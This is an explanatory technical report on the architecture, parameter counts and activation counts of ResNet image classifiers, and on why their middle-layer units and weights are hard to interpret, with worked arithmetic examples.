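# Why the layers and units of large image classifiers such as ResNet are hard to interpret

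## What an image classifier computes and what its parts are called

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each of a fixed set of categories, such as "goldfish" or "great white shark". For most of the 2010s, the leading classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic steps. An automatic training process, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers used in these steps. ResNet ("residual network") is a family of such networks with between 18 and 152 layers. He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research introduced it in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) and won that year's ImageNet classification contest with it.

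The 50-layer version, ResNet-50, became a standard model for research. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) described ResNets as the default architecture in studies, and *Local learning is all you need* (2026) still used ResNet-50 as a control model in work that compares networks with the brain. Anyone can download ResNet-50 and read every number in it, but explaining what those numbers do is harder. The field that tries to explain them is called interpretability.

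### The categories and the training

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by noun. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) counts 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. For the yearly contest, the organizers chose a subset of 1,000 categories, none of which contains another (the list could not include both "dog" and "beagle"). The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and each has only one label, however many things it shows. Researchers train ResNets on 1.28 million of these images and measure their accuracy on 50,000 others.

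Training sets the network's parameters, or weights, which start at random values. The training program runs a batch of labelled photographs through the network, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Kaiming He and colleagues repeated this up to 600,000 times, with 256 photographs in each batch. The parameters then stay fixed, and everything below describes a trained network.

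### From pixels to the first filter

To prepare a photograph of a goldfish for the network, software usually resizes it to 256 pixels, cuts a 224 × 224 square out of the middle, and rescales the red, green and blue values so that each colour averages near zero across typical photographs. PyTorch's *resnet50* documents these steps for a widely used copy of the network. A red value of 200 out of 255 becomes about 1.31, and the photograph becomes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

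The first layer is a convolution with 64 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, in this case 7 pixels high, 7 wide and 3 colours deep, or 147 numbers. The computer lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the number underneath it, adds up the products and records the sum. Then it moves the filter two pixels along and repeats, until it has covered the whole image. The step of two pixels is the stride. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the size of the resulting grid. For an image $i$ pixels wide, a filter $k$ wide, a stride $s$ and a border of $p$ zeros around the image, the output width is

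$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

With $i = 224$, $k = 7$, $s = 2$ and $p = 3$ this comes to 112, so each of the 64 filters produces a 112 × 112 grid of sums.

### One convolution by hand

A small case shows all of the arithmetic. Let the image be 3 × 3 pixels in a single shade of grey, with higher numbers for brighter pixels, and let the filter be 2 × 2 with a stride of 1 and no border:

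$$\text{image} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{filter} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At the top left the filter covers the values 1, 5, 1, 5, and the sum is −1 + 5 − 1 + 5 = 8. One step to the right it covers 5, 1, 5, 1, and the sum is −5 + 1 − 5 + 1 = −8. The two lower positions give −1 + 5 − 1 + 3 = 6 and −5 + 1 − 3 + 5 = −2. The output is

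$$\begin{pmatrix} 8 & -8 \\ 6 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This filter gives large positive sums where the image goes from dark on the left to bright on the right, and large negative sums for the reverse. It is a crude detector of vertical edges. (Signal-processing textbooks would call the operation cross-correlation and keep the word "convolution" for a version with the filter flipped. As Dumoulin and Visin note, the distinction makes no difference when training chooses the filter.)

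If the input has several channels, such as three colours, the filter has a separate set of weights for each channel, and the computer adds the results. Later layers work the same way, except that their input channels are the grids that the previous layer produced. A 3 × 3 filter over 64 grids has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights.

Each output of a convolution depends on only a small patch of the input. The convolution applies the same weights at every position, so a filter that detects edges in the top left corner also detects them everywhere else. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) gives these two properties as the reasons why convolutional networks need comparatively few parameters and why their output shifts with an object when it moves in the picture.

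### Normalization, ReLU and pooling

In a ResNet a step named batch normalization comes directly after each convolution. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed it to make training faster. It subtracts an average $\mu$ from each sum $x$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ that training has set:

$$y = \gamma \, \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

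The full formula also includes a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the batch, so the result for one photograph depends slightly on the others in its batch. In the finished network they are constants, so the step multiplies by one number and adds another, using the same two numbers at every position of a grid. Suppose that for the small filter above $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 4$, $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = -1$. Then $y = 0.5x - 1$, and the four sums become 3, −5, 2 and −2.

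Next comes the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is the function $\max(0, x)$. It leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -5 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

ReLU keeps the response to the dark-to-bright edge and sets the response to the reverse edge to zero. The shift $\beta$ helps determine where that cutoff falls. With $\beta = 3$ instead of −1 and the same filter, the lower right position would have come out at 2 and been kept as well. The network needs ReLU to benefit from its depth, because convolutions in a row with only scaling and shifting between them amount to one larger convolution, whether there are two of them or fifty.

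Pooling shrinks a grid by replacing each small neighbourhood with one number, either the largest value in it (max pooling) or the mean (average pooling). For the 2 × 2 grid above, max pooling gives 3 and average pooling gives 1.25. ResNet-50 applies max pooling once, near the start, shrinking the grids for the goldfish image from 112 × 112 positions to 56 × 56.

Sixteen residual blocks follow and make up most of the network. Each block has a few convolutions, and the network adds their output to the block's input. The grids get coarser and more numerous along the way. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.a1_in1k* lists the shapes at the ends of the four stages: 256 grids of 56 × 56, 512 of 28 × 28, 1,024 of 14 × 14, and 2,048 of 7 × 7. Average pooling then turns each of the last 2,048 grids into one number. The picture of the goldfish is now represented by a list of 2,048 numbers $a_1,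 \dots, a_{2048}$, with no record of where anything was in the picture.

The last layer computes a score for each category $c$ as a weighted sum of that list, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{2048} w_{ck}\, a_k, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{s_j}}.$$

If the score for "goldfish" is 2 higher than the score for "tench", goldfish gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the probability. The network's answer is the category with the highest score. PyTorch distributes two sets of trained weights for ResNet-50, and their top answers match the label on 76.13% and 80.858% of the test photographs. Both sets use the same network layout but were trained with different recipes. So a finding about "unit 11" of some layer applies to one set of weights, and there is no reason to expect unit 11 in the other set to do the same job.

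### Names for the parts

A layer is one step of the sequence, usually a convolution with the normalization and ReLU that follow it. A unit is one output channel of a convolutional layer, produced by one filter applied at every position. The first layer of ResNet-50 has 64 units. An activation is the value a unit takes at one position for one image, and the grid of its values at all positions in that image is the unit's activation map. In the small example, the filter with its scale and shift is the unit, the number 3 is an activation, and the 2 × 2 grid is the activation map.

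Papers may use "neuron", "channel" or "feature map" for what this report calls a unit, but "neuron" sometimes means a unit at a single position only. *Feature Visualization* writes $\text{layer}_n[x,y,z]$ for channel $z$ at position $(x, y)$ and $\text{layer}_n[:,:,z]$ for the whole channel. A unit in the 14 × 14 stage has 196 activations for every image, so an experimenter has to decide whether to take their maximum, their mean or the one at the middle position.

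The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input image that can affect its activation at one position. In the first layer it is a patch of 7 × 7 pixels. It grows with depth because later filters combine neighbouring positions that already cover patches of the image. It is 11 × 11 pixels after the max pooling and 19 × 19 after the first 3 × 3 convolution in the residual blocks. Before the end of the 14 × 14 stage it is wider than the photograph. From there on, it is impossible to tell for certain from a position in the grid which pixels were responsible for the activation.

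A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. The weights can be negative, as the textbook chapter *Learned Features* points out. If unit A has the activation 5 and unit B has 2 at some position, the direction with weight 0.8 on A, −0.6 on B and zero on all other units has the value 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 there. A single unit is the direction whose only non-zero weight is on that unit. Directions matter because training does not force each recognizable property of an image to have its own unit.

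### Three counts

People describe the size of a network with three different numbers and often mix them up. For ResNet-50 they are as follows.

| What is counted | Number in ResNet-50 | When it takes new values |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 25,557,032 | Only during training |
| Units | 22,720, or 26,560 with the convolutions on the shortcuts | The number follows from the design |
| Activations | About 11.1 million for a 224 × 224 image | With every new image |

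The parameter total is for the PyTorch version. *Local learning is all you need* reports 25,583,592 for the version in Keras, another software library. The Keras version has 26,560 more parameters, one for each unit, because it gives every filter an additive constant. These constants have no effect, because the batch normalization that follows subtracts them out.

The unit counts are sums from the table of layers that He and colleagues published. The activation count follows the definition in *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020), which is the total size of the outputs of all convolutions. Counting after the ReLU gives a lower number. *CrypTFlow2* (2020), a paper on running networks on encrypted data, reports 9,006,592.

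The number of activations, unlike the number of parameters, also depends on the size of the picture. Hugging Face gives 18.4 million activations for the same network on images of 288 × 288 pixels, with the parameters still at 25.6 million. Over the 50,000 validation photographs at the smaller size, the network produces roughly 555 billion activations, too many for anyone to look through. Reading them would not help much anyway. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes lists of activations as unitless numbers that people cannot readily interpret.

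### Four senses of understanding a unit

A claim to understand a unit can mean quite different things, and much of the disagreement about interpretability comes from sliding between them. Four senses are worth keeping apart:

1. Description: someone can say what activates the unit, for instance "dark-to-bright vertical edges" or "dogs' snouts".
2. Prediction: someone can look at new images and tell, before running the network, which of them will activate the unit strongly.
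3. Effect: someone knows how the network's answers would change if the unit were switched off or altered.
4. Computation: someone knows how the unit's activation arises from the units in earlier layers.

Four weights, a scale and a shift define the small edge detector's computation. From these numbers, a reader can readily describe what the detector responds to and predict its response to a new patch by hand. Its effect on a classifier's output remains unknown because the example doesn't include a classifier.

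In a real network, a unit can more easily be interpretable in one of these senses but not another. A researcher might see a dog in each of the ten photographs that activate a unit most and label the unit "dogs", even though it also responds to something unrelated that did not make the top ten. The label would describe those ten photographs correctly but fail to predict the unit's response to others. Even a unit with an accurate description may have little effect on the network's output if other units carry the same information.

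The exact computation of a unit is always available, because its weights are stored in the model file. But a person can't understand what the unit does from 576 multiplications per position, especially when their inputs are the results of earlier multiplications. Researchers want a description that is shorter than the arithmetic but gives nearly the same results, such as "this unit combines a left-facing curve with a right-facing one". Whether most units have such descriptions, and how much accuracy the descriptions lose, are empirical questions.

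Which of these four kinds of understanding can anyone get for a network with 25.6 million parameters and more than 20,000 units, and for how many of the units?

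## How a ResNet reaches tens of millions of parameters

About two thirds of ResNet-50's 25.6 million parameters are in its last ten layers. Both the total and this uneven distribution follow from a few design choices that He and colleagues made in 2015 while trying to get around a problem with training deep networks.

### Deeper networks that trained worse

By 2015 the best image classifiers had between 16 and 30 layers, and adding layers had usually improved accuracy. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, compared networks of 11 to 19 layers (now known as VGG) and found that the deeper ones made fewer mistakes, although the gains levelled off at 19.

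Kaiming He and colleagues tried going further by training two "plain" networks, which are stacked convolutions without shortcuts, one with 18 layers and one with 34. The 18-layer network's top answer was wrong for 27.94% of the validation photographs, compared with 28.54% for the 34-layer network, so the extra 16 layers made accuracy slightly worse.

The 34-layer network also had the higher error on the training images throughout training, so its higher error on new photographs was not simply overfitting, where a larger network memorizes its training images and does badly on others. He and colleagues called this rise in training error with depth the degradation problem. They also saw it on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, where a plain network with 56 layers had a higher training error than one with 20. A plain network with 110 layers got more than 60%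 of the images wrong.

This is odd, because a deeper network can in principle always do at least as well as a shallower one. The trained 18-layer network could be extended with 16 layers that each pass their input on unchanged, giving a 34-layer network with exactly the same error. So parameter values at least this good exist for the 34-layer network, but training failed to find them.

Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients, the usual explanation, were unlikely to be the cause of the problem with deep plain networks. When gradients vanish, the error signal shrinks as it passes backwards through the layers, and the early layers can end up barely learning. But the researchers had used batch normalization and checked that the backward signals had a healthy size. Training for three times as long did not remove the problem either. They conjectured that deep plain networks improve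 extremely slowly, and left the reason to future work.

### Adding the input back

Their remedy changes what a group of layers has to compute. Let $x$ be the activations that enter two or three consecutive layers, and let $F(x)$ be what those layers make of them. A plain network hands $F(x)$ to the next layer. A ResNet hands on

$$y = F(x) + x.$$

The layers now only have to produce the difference between the desired output and the input, which is the "residual" in the network's name. The layers and the addition form a residual block, and the connection that carries $x$ around the layers is called the shortcut. The block's last ReLU comes after the addition.

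Suppose an activation has the value 3 when it enters a block, and the block's convolutions produce −1 for the same channel and position. The output is max(0, 3 − 1) = 2. If the convolutions produce 0 instead, the output is 3, the same as the input. A block whose weights are all zero therefore passes every activation on unchanged. (The inputs have already been through a ReLU, so none of them is negative and the block's own ReLU leaves them alone.)

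Without a shortcut, two layers with all their weights at zero would output only zeros. To copy 64 channels, each of their 3 × 3 filters would need a 1 in exactly the right place and a 0 in the other 575. With the shortcut, zero weights pass the input through unchanged. Training can easily reach that setting and make small changes from there.

With shortcuts added, the 18-layer network had an error of 27.88% and the 34-layer network 25.03%. The shortcuts barely changed the final accuracy at 18 layers, though the network learned faster early on. At 34 layers, they cut the error by 3.5 percentage points. The shortcuts in this comparison had no parameters, so the improvement didn't come from a larger parameter count.

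He and colleagues also measured how strongly the layers of their CIFAR-10 networks responded. The responses were generally smaller in ResNets than in plain networks, and smaller again in deeper ResNets. This fits the idea that each block changes its input only slightly, although it doesn't explain why training plain networks fails. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* has an option that applies this idea at the start of training by setting the last scale in each block to zero, so that every block initially leaves its input unchanged. According to a comment in the code, this improves accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3%.

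A very deep network can train well and still classify new images less accurately than a shallower one. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet with 1,202 layers reached a training error below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for the best run with 110 layers. He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, since the larger network had 19.4 million parameters for 50,000 training images. The shortcuts also affect interpretability, because they give information many different paths through the network.

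### The weights in one block

The number of weights in a convolution with filters of $k \times k$ positions is

$$k \times k \times C_{\text{in}} \times C_{\text{out}},$$

where $C_{\text{in}}$ is the number of channels going in and $C_{\text{out}}$ the number coming out. The first layer of ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 × 3 × 64 = 9,408 weights.

The formula shows why designers moved to small filters. Three 3 × 3 convolutions in a row cover the same 7 × 7 patch as a single 7 × 7 convolution. Simonyan and Zisserman counted $3 \times 9C^2 = 27C^2$ weights for the three small convolutions and $49C^2$ for the large one, with $C$ channels throughout. For 64 channels, that is 110,592 weights against 200,704. The small convolutions also come with three ReLUs instead of one.

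ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 use a basic block of two 3 × 3 convolutions. At 64 channels it has 2 × 9 × 64 × 64 = 73,728 weights. For the deeper versions, He and colleagues worried about training time and switched to a bottleneck block with three convolutions. In the earliest blocks of this kind, the block receives 256 channels and treats them as follows:

1. A 1 × 1 convolution reduces the 256 channels to 64, which takes 256 × 64 = 16,384 weights.
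2. A 3 × 3 convolution works on those 64 channels, with 9 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights.
3. Another 1 × 1 convolution expands the 64 channels to 256 again, with 16,384 weights.

The total is 69,632 weights, slightly fewer than in the basic block, even though this block outputs four times as many channels. Two 3 × 3 convolutions working directly on 256 channels would need 1,179,648 weights, about 17 times as many. A year earlier, in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) had also reduced the number of channels before larger filters in GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 contest.

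Adding $x$ to $F(x)$ only works if both have the same shape, and in a few blocks they don't, because the block outputs more channels than it receives. There the shortcut itself contains a 1 × 1 convolution $W_s$, which turns $x$ into the right shape:

$$y = F(x) + W_s x.$$

A projection shortcut uses learned weights to change the shape of its input, while the ordinary identity shortcut passes its input through unchanged. He and colleagues compared three arrangements in a 34-layer network. Filling the missing channels with zeros gave an error of 25.03%, using projections only where the shape changes gave 24.52%, and using projections everywhere gave 24.19%. They chose to use projections only where the shape changes. A projection from 256 channels to 256 would add 65,536 weights to a bottleneck block, nearly doubling its size.

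### Counting ResNet-50

ResNet-50 has 16 bottleneck blocks in four stages, which He and colleagues call conv2_x, conv3_x, conv4_x and conv5_x. PyTorch calls them layer1 to layer4, so "layer4" in a paper usually means conv5_x, which has nine convolutions on its main path. The three convolutions in each block, plus the first convolution and the final layer, make 50 layers. The total parameter count also includes the weights of the four projections on the shortcuts, which aren't counted among the 50 layers.

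The first block of conv2_x receives 64 channels, because it follows the first layer. Its three convolutions have 4,096, 36,864 and 16,384 weights, and its projection from 64 to 256 channels has another 16,384, which makes 73,728. The other two blocks have 69,632 each, so the stage has 212,992. The same arithmetic for every stage, using the layer sizes that He and colleagues published, gives these counts:

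| Part of ResNet-50 | What it contains | Parameters (arithmetic) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 64 filters of 7 × 7 | 9,408 | 0.04% |
| conv2_x | 3 blocks, 64 channels inside and 256 out | 212,992 | 0.8% |
| conv3_x | 4 blocks, 128 inside and 512 out | 1,212,416 | 4.7% |
| conv4_x | 6 blocks, 256 inside and 1,024 out | 7,077,888 | 27.7% |
| conv5_x | 3 blocks, 512 inside and 2,048 out | 14,942,208 | 58.5% |
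| Batch normalization | A scale and a shift for each of 26,560 channels | 53,120 | 0.2% |
| Final layer | 2,048 × 1,000 weights and 1,000 constants | 2,049,000 | 8.0% |
| Total | | 25,557,032 | 100% |

PyTorch lists the same total. The number of multiplications per image also matches PyTorch's figure. It is 4.089 billion, found by multiplying the number of weights in each layer by the number of positions where the network applies them, then adding the results.

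The last stage holds 58% of the parameters because its convolutions have the most channels. ResNet follows a rule from the VGG networks that doubles the number of channels whenever the activation maps shrink to half their height and width. Both $C_{\text{in}}$ and $C_{\text{out}}$ then double, so the number of weights in a convolution quadruples. The 3 × 3 convolution of a bottleneck block has 36,864 weights in conv2_x, 147,456 in conv3_x, 589,824 in conv4_x and 2,359,296 in conv5_x.

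The rule is meant to keep the amount of computation per layer constant. The maps in conv2_x have 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions and those in conv5_x have 7 × 7 = 49. Multiplying positions by weights gives 115,605,504 multiplications for a 3 × 3 convolution in either stage. The heavy concentration of parameters at the end is a by-product of balancing computing time across the stages. The conv4_x stage has twice as many blocks as conv5_x, but each block is a quarter of the size, so the stage has roughly half as many weights.

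In ResNet-50, the 3 × 3 convolutions hold 11.3 million weights, the 1 × 1 convolutions inside the blocks hold 9.4 million, and the four projections hold 2.8 million. More than a third of the network's parameters are thus in 1 × 1 convolutions inside the blocks, which only mix channels at a single position and can't detect an edge or any other spatial pattern in their input.

### The other four ResNets

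ResNet-101 is ResNet-50 with 17 more blocks in conv4_x. Each of these blocks has 1,114,112 convolution weights and 3,072 parameters for batch normalization, or 1,117,184 together, so the total is

$$25{,}557{,}032 + 17 \times 1{,}117{,}184 = 44{,}549{,}160.$$

ResNet-152 adds 13 more of the same blocks, and also four blocks in conv3_x with 280,064 parameters each:

$$44{,}549{,}160 + 13 \times 1{,}117{,}184 + 4 \times 280{,}064 = 60{,}192{,}808.$$

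The two smaller models, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, use basic blocks, and the same formula gives 11,689,512 parameters for ResNet-18 and 21,797,672 for ResNet-34. All of these totals match PyTorch's. The accuracies below also come from PyTorch and are for weights trained with a recipe close to the original.

| Network | Blocks in the four stages | Parameters | Multiplications per image | Top answer correct |
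|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 11,689,512 | 1.8 billion | 69.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 21,797,672 | 3.7 billion | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 25,557,032 | 4.1 billion | 76.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 3, 4, 23, 3 | 44,549,160 | 7.8 billion | 77.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 3, 8, 36, 3 | 60,192,808 | 11.5 billion | 78.3% |

ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 have the same arrangement of blocks. ResNet-50 has 3.8 million more parameters, but the convolutions on its main path have about 0.4 million fewer weights than those in ResNet-34. The increase comes from the projections and the final layer, which receives 2,048 numbers per image in ResNet-50 and 512 in ResNet-34.

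In deeper ResNets, a larger share of the parameters is in the middle of the network. By the same arithmetic, conv4_x holds 58% of the parameters in ResNet-101 and 67% in ResNet-152. The layers and units in this stage are also the hardest to interpret, because they are many layers away from both the pixels and the category scores.

### Channels and activations

ResNet-50 has 26,560 channels, of which 3,840 belong to the projections on the shortcuts. A channel has 883 weights on average, but a 3 × 3 filter in conv5_x has 9 × 512 = 4,608.

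The activations have almost the opposite distribution from the parameters. For a 224 × 224 image, counting the output of every convolution in PyTorch's version gives the following (again by arithmetic):

| Part of ResNet-50 | Output channels | Activations per image | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 64 | 802,816 | 7.2% |
| conv2_x | 1,408 | 4,415,488 | 39.7% |
| conv3_x | 3,584 | 3,110,912 | 28.0% |
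| conv4_x | 10,240 | 2,157,568 | 19.4% |
| conv5_x | 11,264 | 627,200 | 5.6% |
| Total | 26,560 | 11,113,984 | 100% |

The first convolution and conv2_x together have less than 1% of the network's parameters but produce 47% of its activations. Conv5_x has 58% of the parameters and produces under 6% of the activations. The network uses each first-layer weight 12,544 times per image, once for every position of a 112 × 112 grid, but uses most conv5_x weights only 49 times.

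So someone going through ResNet-50's weights will spend most of their time at the end of the network, but near the beginning if they are going through its activations.

Changing which convolution halves the grid changes the number of activations but not the number of parameters. In the original design, the first 1 × 1 convolution of a stage halves the grid by moving two positions at a time. PyTorch's version does this in the 3 × 3 convolution that follows, which improves accuracy and keeps three layers at the larger grid size. The original design produces 10,587,136 activations, about half a million fewer than PyTorch's.

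### Older and newer networks

ResNets were not especially large even when they were new. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest and started the wave of convolutional classifiers, has about 60 million parameters in only 8 layers. VGG-16, from 2014, has 138 million in 16 layers.

Most of VGG-16's parameters are outside its convolutional layers. Its last pooling step outputs 512 grids of 7 × 7 numbers, or 25,088 numbers in total. A fully connected layer then connects each of these to each of its 4,096 units, which takes 25,088 × 4,096 = 102,760,448 weights, or 74% of the network's parameters. The 13 convolutional layers together have fewer than 15 million parameters, which is fewer than ResNet-50 has in conv5_x alone.

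ResNets keep their final layer small by first averaging each grid down to a single number. If ResNet-50 fed all 2,048 × 7 × 7 = 100,352 numbers into its final layer, that layer would need about 100 million weights instead of 2 million, and the network would be about five times as large.

GoogLeNet averages in the same way and is much smaller still. The counts that Szegedy and colleagues give for its 22 layers add up to about 6.8 million parameters. Published figures for these older networks are not entirely consistent. Szegedy and colleagues write that GoogLeNet has 12 times fewer parameters than AlexNet, but AlexNet's 60 million divided by 6.8 million is about 9. *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), a survey of deep learning, gives more consistent figures of 7 million for GoogLeNet and 60 million for AlexNet, but it lists VGG-16's 138 million as the count for VGG-19. Simonyan and Zisserman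 report 144 million for VGG-19.

The largest image networks today are a few hundred times the size of ResNet-50. Most are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and let every patch exchange information with all the others, instead of sliding filters over the image. They are also usually encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use and have no fixed set of categories, much like a ResNet without its final layer.

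*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision transformer from Meta with 6.7 billion parameters in 40 blocks. It has 262 times as many parameters as ResNet-50 and an average of 168 million per block, more than all of VGG-16. An older transformer, ViT-22B from 2023, has 22 billion.

Research from October 2026 mostly uses models below that size. *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic* (2026) compares 18 vision transformers with between 22 million and 7 billion parameters. Systems that answer questions about pictures have far more parameters, but most of them are in the part that handles language. According to *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), the 241-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 has an image encoder with 5.5 billion parameters, and the versions of Qwen3-VL have image encoders with 0.3 or 0.4 billion.

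Convolutional networks have grown less. *Beyond Resolution* (2026) compares networks for finding the same object in different photographs, including ConvNeXt V2-H, a convolutional network with 657 million parameters. It also still includes ResNet-50, which researchers have spent a decade trying to interpret and which is small by current standards.

### What the total measures

The parameter count measures how many numbers training had to set and how much space they take up. At four bytes each, the parameters of ResNet-50 fill about 102 million bytes, which is nearly all of the file that people download. The count is also an upper limit on how much a complete description of the network would have to cover, since the design and the stored numbers determine every output. (The file also holds an average and a variance for each channel, which batch normalization needs and which the total leaves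 out.)

Parameter count is a poor guide to accuracy. In tests by He and colleagues, the correct label was missing from VGG-16's five highest-scoring categories for 9.33% of photographs. They list a rate of 9.15% for GoogLeNet, which has a twentieth as many parameters. Two sets of ResNet-50 weights differ by almost five percentage points in accuracy but have exactly the same number of parameters. Whether the units of larger networks are easier to understand is a separate question that only experiments on the units can answer.

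The parameter count also doesn't determine how many units there are to explain. PyTorch's Wide ResNet-50-2 has twice as many channels inside each block as ResNet-50 and 68.9 million parameters. With the simple training recipe, it classifies 78.5% of the validation photographs correctly, compared with 78.3% for ResNet-152, and the two networks use almost the same number of multiplications. ResNet-152 has fewer parameters but, counted the same way as before, it has 75,712 output channels, more than twice the 34,112 in Wide ResNet-50-2.

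AlexNet and ResNet-152 both have about 60 million parameters, but AlexNet has 8 layers and ResNet-152 has 152. Someone who wants to know how the score for "goldfish" arises from the pixels must account for 7 layers of intermediate results in AlexNet and 151 in ResNet-152.

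## Why the weights of a middle layer cannot be read directly

The first convolution of ResNet-50 is easy to read. Each of its 64 filters has 7 × 7 weights for each of red, green and blue, so it can be displayed as a tiny colour image, with mid-grey for zero. Most of the filters look like striped patches at various angles, or patches where one colour borders a contrasting one.

The printed filter also shows what the unit responds to. If $w$ is the list of a filter's 147 weights and $x$ is the list of 147 numbers in a patch of the image, the filter's sum is $w \cdot x$, and

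$$w \cdot x \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert,$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. The two sides are equal when $x$ is a positive multiple of $w$. So among all patches with the same overall contrast, the one that looks like the filter gives the highest sum. (If the batch normalization that follows has a negative scale, the unit prefers the photographic negative.)

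Researchers often print first-layer weights for this reason, but they rarely look at the weights of any other layer (Voss, Cammarata et al., *Visualizing Weights*, 2021).

### One unit in the middle of conv4_x

The third of the six blocks in conv4_x contains a 3 × 3 convolution with 256 filters. Each filter has 9 × 256 = 2,304 weights, nine for each of its 256 input channels. Suppose the largest weight in one filter belongs to input channel 117, at the top left position. Then the sum for a unit that uses this filter rises when channel 117 has a high activation one step up and one step to the left of the unit's position.

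A unit's weights on channel 117 can't be interpreted unless we know what activates that channel. A 1 × 1 convolution computes channel 117 from 1,024 other channels, using another 1,024 weights, and those channels are no better understood.

The inequality above still holds for this filter, so its weights still show the input that would give it the highest sum. But that input has 256 channels instead of the three colours of an image, and nobody knows what any of those channels represents. The network may not even be able to produce such an input, because a typical filter has many negative weights, while the activations have been through a ReLU and so are never negative.

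Voss and colleagues displayed filters from InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet, by using a standard technique to compress the input channels to three and showing those as red, green and blue. The resulting pictures have orderly spatial patterns, so training has clearly produced something other than noise. In the last few layers, the patterns are all horizontal bands. But the pictures don't show what the filters do in the network, because each colour stands for a mixture of unidentified channels.

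Voss and colleagues compare the problem to reverse-engineering a compiled program. All the instructions are there, but the variable names are gone. Someone has to work out what each stored value represents before they can understand an instruction like "add these two".

### The number of weights

Reading ResNet-50's 25.6 million parameters at one per second would take about 296 days. The 2,304 weights of the unit in conv4_x would take 38 minutes, and the 262,144 weights that produce its 256 inputs would take three days.

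This is a lot of work but feasible, and a team could divide it up. A reader could also skip the small weights. Voss and colleagues generally start with the largest ones, but they warn that a long tail of small weights remains and that they don't know how much they matter. Small weights can have a large combined effect, since a thousand weights of 0.01 add up to more than one weight of 1.

### A weight's effect depends on the image

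Even if every input were identified, the weights alone would not determine how one unit affects a unit two layers later, because the ReLU in between sometimes lets a change through and sometimes blocks it.

Voss and colleagues give an example from InceptionV1. Some of its units are boundary detectors, which respond where a finely textured area meets a smooth one, whichever side the texture is on. A simplified version shows the difficulty. Let $t_L$ and $t_R$ be the amounts of fine texture on the left and right of a patch. Two units in the next layer compute

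$$A = \max(0,\; t_L - t_R), \qquad B = \max(0,\; t_R - t_L),$$

and the boundary detector adds them up. With $t_L = 5$ and $t_R = 1$, $A$ is 4 and $B$ is 0, so the detector's value is 4. The mirror image gives 4 as well, and a patch with equal texture on both sides gives 0.

Adding 1 to the texture on the left raises the detector's value from 4 to 5 in the first image but lowers it from 4 to 3 in the mirror image, even though the weights are the same. A common shortcut is to ignore the ReLUs, multiply the weights along each route, and add up the products. For the texture on the left, this gives (1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = 0, and the result for the right is the same. By this calculation, texture has no effect on the boundary detector, although the detector responds only to texture.

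### Many sets of weights for the same function

The order of a layer's filters in a weight file is arbitrary. Swapping two of the 256 filters in the unit's layer, along with the corresponding input channels in the next convolution, leaves every output of the block unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that the same holds for a general layer, because the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. The filters in this one layer can be put in 256!, or about $10^{507}$, orders that all give the same classifier, so a unit's number carries no information about what the unit does.

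The sizes of the weights are partly arbitrary too. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists batch normalization as one cause. The small edge detector from the start of this report has weights of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 4. Multiplying its weights by ten turns the sums 8, −8, 6 and −2 into 80, −80, 60 and −20, but the standard deviation also rises to 40, so the normalized results stay the same.

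A unit's scale and shift after the normalization can also be multiplied by any positive $\alpha$ without changing what the unit contributes to the next layer, as long as the next layer's weights on that unit are divided by $\alpha$. This works because $\max(0, \alpha z) = \alpha \max(0, z)$. For example, an activation of 3 multiplied by a weight of 0.4 contributes 1.2. Doubling the scale and shift makes the activation 6, and halving the weight to 0.2 keeps the contribution at 1.2. So whether 0.4 is a "large" weight depends on the typical size of the activation it multiplies.

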